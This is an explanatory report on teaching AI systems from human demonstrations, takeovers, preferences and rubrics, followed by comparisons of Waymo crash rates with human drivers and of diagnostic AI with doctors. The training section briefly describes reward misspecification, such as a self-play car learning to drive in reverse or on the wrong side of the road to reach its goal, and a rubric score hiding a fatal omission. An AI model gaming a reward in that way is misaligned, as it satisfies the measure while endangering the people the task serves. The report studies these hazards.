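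But the 8% also shows the method's limit. A model can be confident and wrong, perhaps because it learned from the same faulty labels, and active learning will then skip the cases where correction would help the model most. Engineers can reduce this risk by adding some randomly chosen cases to each round. They also need a separate random sample for testing, because the error rate on a set of difficult cases is a poor estimate of the error rate in ordinary use.

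### Demonstrations and compounding errors

To teach by demonstration, a person performs the task while the system records the situation and the person's actions. Behavior cloning trains a model on these recordings as it would on labeled images, treating the person's action as the right answer. It is popular in driving because people already drive and don't have to explain their decisions, such as why they slowed down beside an ice cream van.

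A driving model's actions affect what it sees next, whereas a program's mistake on one mammogram doesn't affect which one it receives next. A small steering error can carry a car into a position that is missing from the recordings, as seems to have happened to NVIDIA's models in the simulator. The model is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations it learned from.

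Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put a limit on how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the cloned model chooses a different action from the expert in the situations the expert meets. The task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Then

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

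The square arises because a mistake at any of the T steps can spoil all the steps that follow. Ross and colleagues point out that in some tasks the extra loss does grow this fast.

If ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, which might represent ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second, the chance of making a first mistake is about 1%. If that mistake comes halfway through on average and ruins every later step, the expected number of bad steps is about 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, and the formula gives an upper limit of 1. If the car recovered immediately from every mistake, the expected number would be εT, or 0.01. Doubling the length of the drive would double the expected number with immediate recovery but quadruple the upper limit.

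To get closer to the lower figure, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the engineers train a first model on the recordings.
2. The model performs the task, sometimes with the expert in control for part of the time, and the system records the situations that arise.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
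4. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new model on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the model that performs best in validation.

The expert now teaches the model how to recover from its own mistakes. Apart from a fixed term, the limit on the extra cost becomes uεT, where ε is now the error on situations that the models reach. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the limit grows only in proportion to T, but if one mistake ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than for cloning. DAgger should therefore help a lot with a car that drifts in its lane, but much less with one that pulls out in front of a truck.

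Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. With plain cloning, more laps of expert driving did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed the player right up against one. The cloned player often got stuck in that position.

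A fall in a game injures no one, but on a public road, step 2 would put a partly trained model in control of a car. Engineers therefore need a simulator or a person ready to take over.

### Learning from takeovers

The system can also learn from the times when a person takes over. *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces how later methods changed when the expert gets involved. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take control, while ThriftyDAgger bases the decision on how unfamiliar and risky the situation is.

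A takeover carries more information than an ordinary demonstration. The person's action suggests what the system should have done, and the system's behavior just before the takeover was probably bad. Long stretches without a takeover suggest acceptable behavior. How much weight each clue deserves depends on how people intervene.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, in 24 training runs. People tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed for a while. The robot's chosen action was about equally good whether or not the person intervened, contrary to the assumption in some existing methods that a person steps in as soon as the robot chooses a bad action. The people's corrections were worse than ordinary human demonstrations of the same tasks.

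Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treated a correction as a hint. Their method gives the robot a bonus for trying actions like the person's, and the bonus shrinks as people intervene less. They tested this on a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in half of 30 trials, while a robot that combined reward with direct imitation of the corrections never completed the task. In a second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the success rates were 70% and 30%, in only ten trials each. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality.

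Nobody was in danger in these experiments, so a driver may react differently when a crash looks likely. But if supervisors mainly notice when progress stalls, they may give few corrections to a system that is moving quickly through its task but is about to cause an accident.

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence used corrections on a larger scale to teach a two-armed robot to assemble cardboard boxes. In each of two rounds, the robot made 600 attempts on its own and 360 in which an expert intervened by remote control. They trained a second model to predict how close each attempt was to success and used its predictions to mark actions as good or bad, but they always marked human corrections as good. The robot's hourly output fell after the first round but was double the starting figure after the second. It folded and labeled about 90%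 of the boxes within the ten-minute limit.

The experiment does not show how much the corrections contributed, because both kinds of attempt went into the same training. Amin and colleagues value corrections mainly for fixing large mistakes. Taking over disrupts the task, and even experts cannot use it to improve subtle qualities such as speed.

Ordinary drivers also correct their cars, often because of personal preference. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) tested a speed control system at Porsche with 43 people in a simulator. After each drive, the system adjusted its speed along the route by averaging its own speed with the driver's. It also started each pedal correction slightly before the point where the driver had pressed the pedal, to allow for slow reactions. The share of time drivers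 spent overriding the system fell from 54.7% to 23.0%. Everyone drove the standard version first, so practice may explain part of the drop.

Fewer interventions do not necessarily mean safer driving. The standard system never exceeded the speed limit, but the learning version could exceed it where a driver had previously pressed the accelerator. It also learned from accidental interventions, which drivers found difficult to undo.

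### Preferences and rubrics

Judging a result is sometimes easier than producing it. A passenger who cannot drive can still say which of two rides felt better. Learning from human feedback usually starts with such comparisons. A person sees outputs A and B and picks one, and a reward model learns to give each output a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Further training adjusts the main model to produce higher-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

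Some methods learn from the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies one to takeovers in simulated driving. Training began with DAgger so that the model could cope with these situations at all. Then, for each takeover, the method treated the supervisor's action as preferred to the model's and trained the model to make it relatively more probable. The driving score was 12.5% higher than the previous best method's on the same benchmark. However, the supervisor was a program with perfect knowledge of the scene, which saw more and reacted sooner than a person would. It took over when it foresaw a collision or when its steering differed enough from the model's.

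Comparing two outputs shows only which is better, and both may be dangerous. Raters can judge only what they notice, so a passenger might prefer a smooth ride without noticing that the car passed too close to a cyclist. A model trained on such preferences will learn to drive smoothly but pass cyclists too closely.

A rubric makes the standard more explicit by listing what a good answer should contain and giving points for each item. *TheraAgent* (2026) describes HealthBench, an OpenAI-led set of medical conversations for testing language models. Licensed physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and an answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible. Developers can also use such scores to train models, and *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) cites work that uses rubrics as the reward.

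A rubric lets doctors teach without writing the perfect answer themselves, but the total score can hide a fatal omission. Suppose a patient describes heart attack symptoms, and the rubric gives 10 points for advising an immediate emergency call and 4 points for each of five less urgent items. An answer that omits the call but covers everything else scores 20 out of 30, while one with only the call scores 10. Doctors can avoid this by making the call a condition for passing, if they think of it when writing the rubric.

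### Human teaching against simulation and reward

All four methods rely on human judgment about particular cases. In reinforcement learning, a system can instead try actions itself, and training makes the actions that lead to a higher reward more likely. People must still define the reward, but they do not have to show the system how to obtain a high one.

This frees the system from the limits of its teacher. Amin and colleagues note that a model that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations. They trained a robot to fold T-shirts with the collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with reward but no human corrections or further demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. In a simulator, a driving model can also crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, and so learn about situations that good drivers avoid.

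Human teaching has the advantage when nobody can write down everything that matters. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. One earlier project needed nine separately tuned reward terms to produce natural driving. *SPACeR* (2025) describes the same divergence from human driving and takes part of the reward from a model trained on human behavior.

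Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data it takes to correct this. They trained cars by self-play, in which every road user in the simulation runs a copy of the same model. A car gained a point for reaching its goal and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. In some versions, they first trained a model to imitate a small amount of human driving, then penalized the self-play model for departing from it. They tested the self-play models in 10,000 new nine-second scenes in which the other road users followed recorded human paths.

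| Training method | Human driving data | Scenes with an at-fault collision | Scenes in which the car left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human data | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Adding half an hour of human driving to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to a lower rate than imitation achieved with 52 days of data. But the cars left the road about twice as often as with self-play alone. None of these models is close to ready for the road, since even a 0.6% rate means one at-fault collision in about 25 minutes of simulated driving. The recorded road users could not react to the car, which makes the test harder than real traffic in some ways. The method also relies on people for more than the 30 minutes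 of driving, since the maps, starting positions and destinations all came from real recordings.

For driving, then, the best use of human data may be to teach the conventions of the road, while simulation provides most of the practice. Medicine allows less trial and error, because nobody can let a program learn by missing thousands of cancers. Biopsies and later diagnoses play a role similar to reward, and they can make a model more accurate than doctors, as biopsies did for the skin cancer programs.

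### Turning incidents into training data

Teaching continues once a system is in use, since every crash, driver takeover or missed cancer is a possible new example, but someone first has to work out the right answer. A crash recording doesn't show what the car should have done, so engineers have to choose a better path or search for one in a simulator. If a woman develops cancer after a clear mammogram, her diagnosis supplies a new label for the old image, but experts need to check whether the cancer was visible at the time. If it wasn't, training on the new label could teach the model to flag healthy tissue as cancer.

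Some errors are also easier to detect than others. A woman the system wrongly recalls has further tests and soon learns that she is healthy, but a missed cancer may take years to appear. Records of takeovers include only the errors that a person noticed. Collected incidents therefore overrepresent mistakes that are easy to catch, and engineers must randomly check apparently uneventful cases to find the rest.

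Even an expert's correction may be wrong. In the review of blood cells, when the model disagreed with the existing label, the label was wrong more often than the model, so a hospital that retrained its software after every disagreement with a doctor could make the software worse. Schwager and colleagues suggest that a car first classify why the driver intervened, then learn only from corrections the driver makes consistently over several trips.

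It also helps to keep a record of who taught the system what. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) describes a robot that learns from its users, with a log of each person's corrections and a copy of the model from before each update. By repeating the updates in order, engineers can reproduce the current model exactly. Removing a bad teacher's influence is harder. A user may only nudge the robot, in which case the recorded action is

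a = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × user's preferred action

If α is 0.3, the robot's own action makes up 70% of the recorded correction, and that action reflects what earlier users taught the robot. Deleting one person's corrections may therefore leave traces of them in corrections recorded later from other people.

Retraining can also introduce new faults. Amin and colleagues start each round from the original pretrained model rather than the latest version because they found that this prevents gradual drift. Since training is underspecified, a new version may fix the incident but behave worse in some other rare situation. Engineers therefore need to rerun earlier incidents before releasing it. They cannot rely on the exact recording used in training, which the model may have memorized. A better test would use new variations, such as the same junction at night or with a cyclist in place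 of the pedestrian.

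## How do the errors of driverless cars compare with those of human drivers?

Crash records give the most direct evidence of how well engineers have taught a driverless car, but they are easy to misread. The injury lawyer Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, counts 1,434 crashes of automated vehicles in NHTSA's file for June 2025 to July 2026, 1,200 of them involving Waymo cars. The file doesn't record how far each company's cars drove, so these counts don't show whether Waymo cars crash more often per mile than other companies' cars.

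### Crashes per mile on similar streets

The human benchmark is how often people crash when driving under comparable conditions. Researchers divide crashes by miles driven, and they have to count crashes the same way for driverless cars and human drivers. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo, which publishes its own comparison, puts the national figures for 2022 at 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company reports every crash that involves one of its vehicles, so the right benchmark is the rate of crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure would make its cars look far more dangerous than they are.

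The human and driverless miles should also come from similar roads. People crash more often in dense city districts than in quiet ones. For years Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways, so researchers leave freeway crashes and miles out of the human figures.

Differences in crash reporting are harder to match. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report any physical contact, whereas human drivers often don't report a dented bumper. NHTSA estimates that about 60% of crashes that damage only property and 32% of those that injure someone are never reported to the police. Researchers can correct for this by raising the human count. For injury crashes, they divide the reported number by 0.68, because only 68 of every 100 are reported. Alternatively, they can lower the company's count by dropping crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

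### The IIHS study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took the second approach for IIHS, which American insurers fund. They started with 1,692 records that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They kept 736 of these after dropping those that happened off public roads or with a person driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car.

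For each of these crashes, the researchers read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79. Waymo cars were in 89 of these 159 crashes, 64 of which happened in driverless operation.

The 64 crashes happened over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate was 0.28 and the human rate was 1.49, so Waymo's was 81% lower.

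| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin data are too sparse to show whether Waymo's cars crash more or less often than human drivers. Waymo had 2 crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

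The mix of cities barely distorted the total, even though more than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while people drove almost as much in Los Angeles as in Phoenix. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles there gives about 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

Which crashes are counted matters much more. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite cases would give 0.5. Neither would be a fair comparison, but the range shows how much the result depends on how one judges short and often partly redacted company descriptions. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that this judgment is subjective, and they counted the "maybe" cases so as not to favor Waymo. Their analysis is independent of Waymo, but the company supplied the crash descriptions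 and the mileage.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo compared its cars' crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, driven in five areas through June 2026, with a human benchmark. It focused on injuries and airbag deployments, which leave less room for judgment about what to count. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

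The last figure is based on a small number of crashes. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.8%. These numbers imply that human drivers would have had about 58 (55 ÷ 0.948) and that Waymo's cars had 3. Some of the difference could be luck, but a fleet whose true average was 9 would have three or fewer only about 2% of the time, and 9 would still be 84% below 58.

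The definition of "serious" also affects the count. Waymo includes a crash only if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death. The severity labels that companies enter in NHTSA's data give a higher number. Teoh and colleagues found two driverless Waymo crashes labeled serious through 2024. Reyes counts four more from June 2025 to July 2026, plus two fatal crashes in 2025. A total of eight would be 86% below 58, although it leaves out any non-fatal serious crashes from the first five months of 2025.

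For injury crashes, the comparison between driverless cars and human drivers depends heavily on the San Francisco benchmark. Waymo weights its human benchmarks toward the districts where its cars drive most. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, these benchmarks closely match the rates that Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found, once those rates are corrected for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the corrected IIHS rate is 1.87.

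Some of this gap is justified, because the IIHS figure covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in San Francisco itself. But the city accounts for over half of the roughly 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had. Using 1.87 as the benchmark there would lower the expected total to about 625. Waymo's cars had about 183, so the reduction would be 71% instead of 82%.

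Part of the difference in injuries is probably because about half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes had no occupants to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell just as much as crashes with injuries.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it reflects how people actually drive. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody has separate mileage figures for them. Waymo cites a study, made with the insurer Swiss Re, that compares its cars with recent human-driven models, which tend to have better safety equipment than older ones. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of those models and 92% fewer than drivers overall.

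### Different kinds of crash

Waymo's cars do not simply have fewer of every type of crash in equal measure. These are some of the types in Waymo's data on injury crashes:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
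| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Usually the other vehicle runs into the Waymo. Among the two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS study, a Waymo hit the car in front twice, a rate 91% lower than for human drivers. Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, though chance could explain that difference. A car that keeps its distance and brakes promptly will rarely hit the vehicle ahead, but it has much less control over whether it is hit from behind.

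NBC Bay Area points out that NHTSA does not record who was at fault, so others have judged fault from the crash descriptions. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was or might have been the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 later crashes, from August 2025 to March 2026, that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo that hit somebody and could plausibly share the blame. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 mph. These descriptions also come from Waymo, which has an interest in how they read.

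When Waymo's cars did contribute to a crash, they had usually been too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp. Over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. A human driver might have taken the same wrong turn, but would probably have kept going to the next exit.

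An earlier study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), compared about 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles, including partly automated ones, with about 35,000 crashes of human drivers. Cars driving themselves did better in most circumstances, but their odds of a crash were about five times as high as human drivers' at dawn or dusk and twice as high when turning. The researchers had no mileage data, so they could not calculate crashes per mile. Waymo's 15 injury crashes at intersections, where cars do much of their turning, suggest that its current cars do not share the weakness in turning.

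### One flaw in every car

Human drivers make mistakes separately, so if one person misreads a junction, the next may get it right. A flaw in a driverless car's software can appear at once in every car that runs it.

Suppose that each of 4,000 human drivers has a one in 4,000 chance of making a certain mistake on any day. On average, one driver a day makes it, and ten almost never make it on the same day. Now suppose that 4,000 driverless cars share a flaw, and the conditions that trigger it occur on one day in 4,000. The average is still one failure a day, but the failures happen together, in all 4,000 cars, about once every 11 years. Both groups would have the same crash rate per mile, but a city's ambulances could cope with the human drivers' crashes and perhaps not with all the driverless cars' crashes on one day.

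According to Understanding AI, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, China, in April 2026, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have resulted.

A whole fleet can also share a flaw without every car failing on the same day. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, Waymo's main competitor at the time. The Cruise car braked hard but ended up on top of her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, but an attentive driver who had just seen a woman go under the car would not have done it. Other Cruise cars with the same software could have made the same mistake, and the company stopped driverless operation that month.

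Waymo's cars may be prone to the opposite error, staying still after a collision when they should move. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Understanding AI speculates that Waymo's engineers had studied the Cruise crash and made their cars more reluctant to move after a collision. If so, that change applied to every Waymo, including this one, which should have moved.

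Shared software also has an advantage, because one update can repair the whole fleet if it works, while each human driver has to learn separately. The Miami Herald reported that Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in May 2026 after some drove onto flooded roads. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that the company recalled nearly 4,000 in June after 13 incidents in freeway construction zones, and kept them off freeways until it could update the software.

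In November, California restricted Waymo's permit because its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, a problem the June recall had evidently not solved. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. Sataua (2026) describes the dispute in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. NHTSA is also investigating whether a 2025 recall stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

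California's finding does not contradict the low crash rates, because both comparisons exclude freeways. The rates also average over many versions of the software, so a new flaw in the latest version could go unnoticed.

### How many miles prove safety

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure them. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death, and its true rate is λ deaths per mile. The probability of seeing no deaths is

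P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

If the true rate is λ deaths per mile, the probability of seeing no deaths in n miles falls to 5% when λn is about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one death more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the true rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 million miles without a death, for example, the bound is 3 deaths per 100 million miles.

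Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. Americans then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

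Waymo's 271.3 million miles come very close to the first figure, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. Reyes lists three through August 2026:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a Waymo was among the vehicles in a multi-car collision. Waymo attributed the crash to a human driver.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot. A second vehicle then struck him.
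- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into an unoccupied Waymo, as Ardary (2026) reported in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*. According to a Forbes report cited by Axios, police found nobody at fault.

Nothing published so far shows that a Waymo caused any of these deaths. A fair comparison must still count them, because the human figures also include drivers who were not at fault.

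The IIHS data provide a suitable benchmark. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's figure partly because a fatal crash between two cars is counted twice, once for each car. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in two by the end of June 2026.

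Two is a third of the six expected at the human rate, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the evidence falls just short of the usual 5% standard. Waymo likewise says it has not driven enough to test for a difference in deaths. With the Dallas crash included, it would take about 350 million miles without a fourth to bring the upper bound on the fleet's rate below the human rate. At its early 2026 pace, the fleet would cover that distance around the end of the year.

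Driverless cars have driven enough miles to show a large reduction in injuries, including serious ones, compared with human drivers. Deaths have probably fallen too, since many of the same crashes cause both. But the ratio of deaths to injuries could differ from that of human drivers, and a failure shared by many cars could quickly change the record if it killed several people at once.

### Other companies and partial automation

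These results apply to Waymo's driverless cars on the city streets where they have driven. In the IIHS study, Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that a person might have reported to the police, but Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

According to Understanding AI, Tesla reported no injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, but it redacts most of the important information from its reports, including the account of what happened. Apollo Go says it has driven more than 118 million driverless miles, enough for a useful comparison with human drivers, but the Chinese government does not publish crash data. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says the American reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

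The figures also do not cover partial automation. A crash in a partly automated car can result from the software's mistake, the driver's failure to catch it, or both, and IIHS warns that monotony and misplaced trust make drivers less attentive. A manufacturer therefore cannot use Waymo's record as evidence that its own partly automated cars are safe.

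## How do the errors of diagnostic AI compare with those of doctors?

Doctors' diagnostic errors are harder to count than car crashes. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, but a misdiagnosed patient may recover anyway or go to another hospital, so the first doctor may never learn of the mistake.

### How often doctors err

Researchers usually look for errors by rereading medical records. For *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, two clinicians reviewed the records of 347 people admitted to five Swiss hospitals in 2022. They found at least one diagnostic error in 52 patients, or 15%, and concluded that the errors had harmed 43 of them. The OECD paper *The economics of diagnostic safety* estimates that up to 15% of diagnoses are inaccurate or delayed. The review *Toward Safer Diagnoses* reports that diagnostic errors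 affect about 5% of patients in American outpatient care.

The rate at which doctors miss a diagnosis varies widely between diseases. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites estimates that doctors miss 2.2% of heart attacks but 62.1% of spinal abscesses. Most doctors consider a heart attack when a patient reports chest pain, but a spinal abscess often starts as back pain, which usually has a harmless cause.

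In 40 of the 52 Swiss patients, the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis. One cause of such errors is premature closure, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis and stops looking for alternatives. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students written cases, some containing a striking but misleading detail. Students would be expected to spend less time on a case if the detail made them stop too early, and more if it made them weigh more possibilities. The researchers concluded that premature closure underlies the students' diagnostic bias.

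Radiologists' most common error is failing to notice an abnormality, and *Neurocognitive Mechanism of Perceptual Errors in Radiologists* reports that the rate has barely changed since 1949. They may never look at the right spot, or they may look straight at it without recognizing the disease. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* cites an estimate that radiologists make errors on 33% of abnormal chest exams. The figure excludes normal exams, so the share of all exams with an error is much lower.

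Radiologists' accuracy also depends on what they expect to find. In a study cited by *Diagnostic Limitations, Patient Characteristics, and Confounding Factors Impacting Neurotologic Lesion Imaging*, readers detected 38% of strokes on CT scans, but 52% when they knew a stroke was suspected. In another, readers of stroke MRI scans agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.60 to 0.67. Fatigue and workload also affect accuracy. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* examined 993 urgent scans that trainees reported overnight. Senior radiologists disagreed with 144 of the reports (14.5%), about seven per shift, but rated only 18 of the disagreements (1.8% of scans) as major.

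### Language models on difficult cases

Many recent comparisons test large language models, which can use a patient's whole history, not just a single image. The model or doctor usually produces a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Researchers often test diagnostic AI on the diagnostic puzzles from Massachusetts General Hospital published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) gave the text of 377 of them to OpenAI's o3 model. The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of cases and in its top ten in 84%.

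The figures for doctors come from an earlier study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 clinicians worked through 302 of the journal's cases. They put the correct diagnosis first in 15.9% of cases before looking anything up, and in 24.3% after using search engines and reference works. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that a JAMA essay compares o3's 60% with the 15.9%, and describes the 302 cases as a subset of the 377. But the two sets only partly overlap, and the 24.3% is a fairer benchmark because doctors can normally look things up. o3's remaining lead of 36 points is too large for the choice of cases to explain, especially as the doctors also saw the images and tables.

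A doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, includes these decisions in its test of doctors and AI systems. Each starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then requests further details from a program that holds the case file. The researchers compared 21 doctors with o3 and with Microsoft's "diagnostic orchestrator", which prompts a model to play a panel of five doctors. One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests of little value.

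| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with o3, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrator with o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. This difference did not favor the AI systems, which tended to do better on the newest cases. Most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers probably don't explain the result either.

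However, the doctors were all generalists, and they could not use books, search engines or colleagues. Nori and colleagues banned these aids partly because the answers are online, but few doctors work without them in practice. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer, for example, refers the patient to a specialist. The fourfold difference therefore exaggerates the AI's advantage over a health service, though probably not over a generalist working alone. The best of the 21 doctors solved 41% of the cases.

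Buckley and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on 72 patients considered by the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American program for people whose doctors have been unable to explain their illnesses despite extensive testing. Given a summary letter for each patient, their system named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases (64%). The network had only a suspected answer for many of these patients. Of the 26 patients the network had diagnosed through its own evaluation, the system was right about 13.

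### Consultations with actors and patients

Google's AMIE is a language model system that interviews patients. In Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues' *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), actors played patients in 159 scenarios. For each scenario, they chatted by text once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and its diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'.

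The researchers then gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' chats. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own chats, and more accurate than the doctors'. So the doctors had gathered information about as well as AMIE, but interpreted it less well.

Doctors rarely diagnose by typing, which may have put them at a disadvantage. A later pilot study, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), compared AMIE with doctors over video, again with actors as patients. AMIE scored 97.5% for reasoning and diagnosis, and the doctors scored 76.2%. The study was small and used automated scoring, but it suggests that typing was not the main reason for AMIE's lead.

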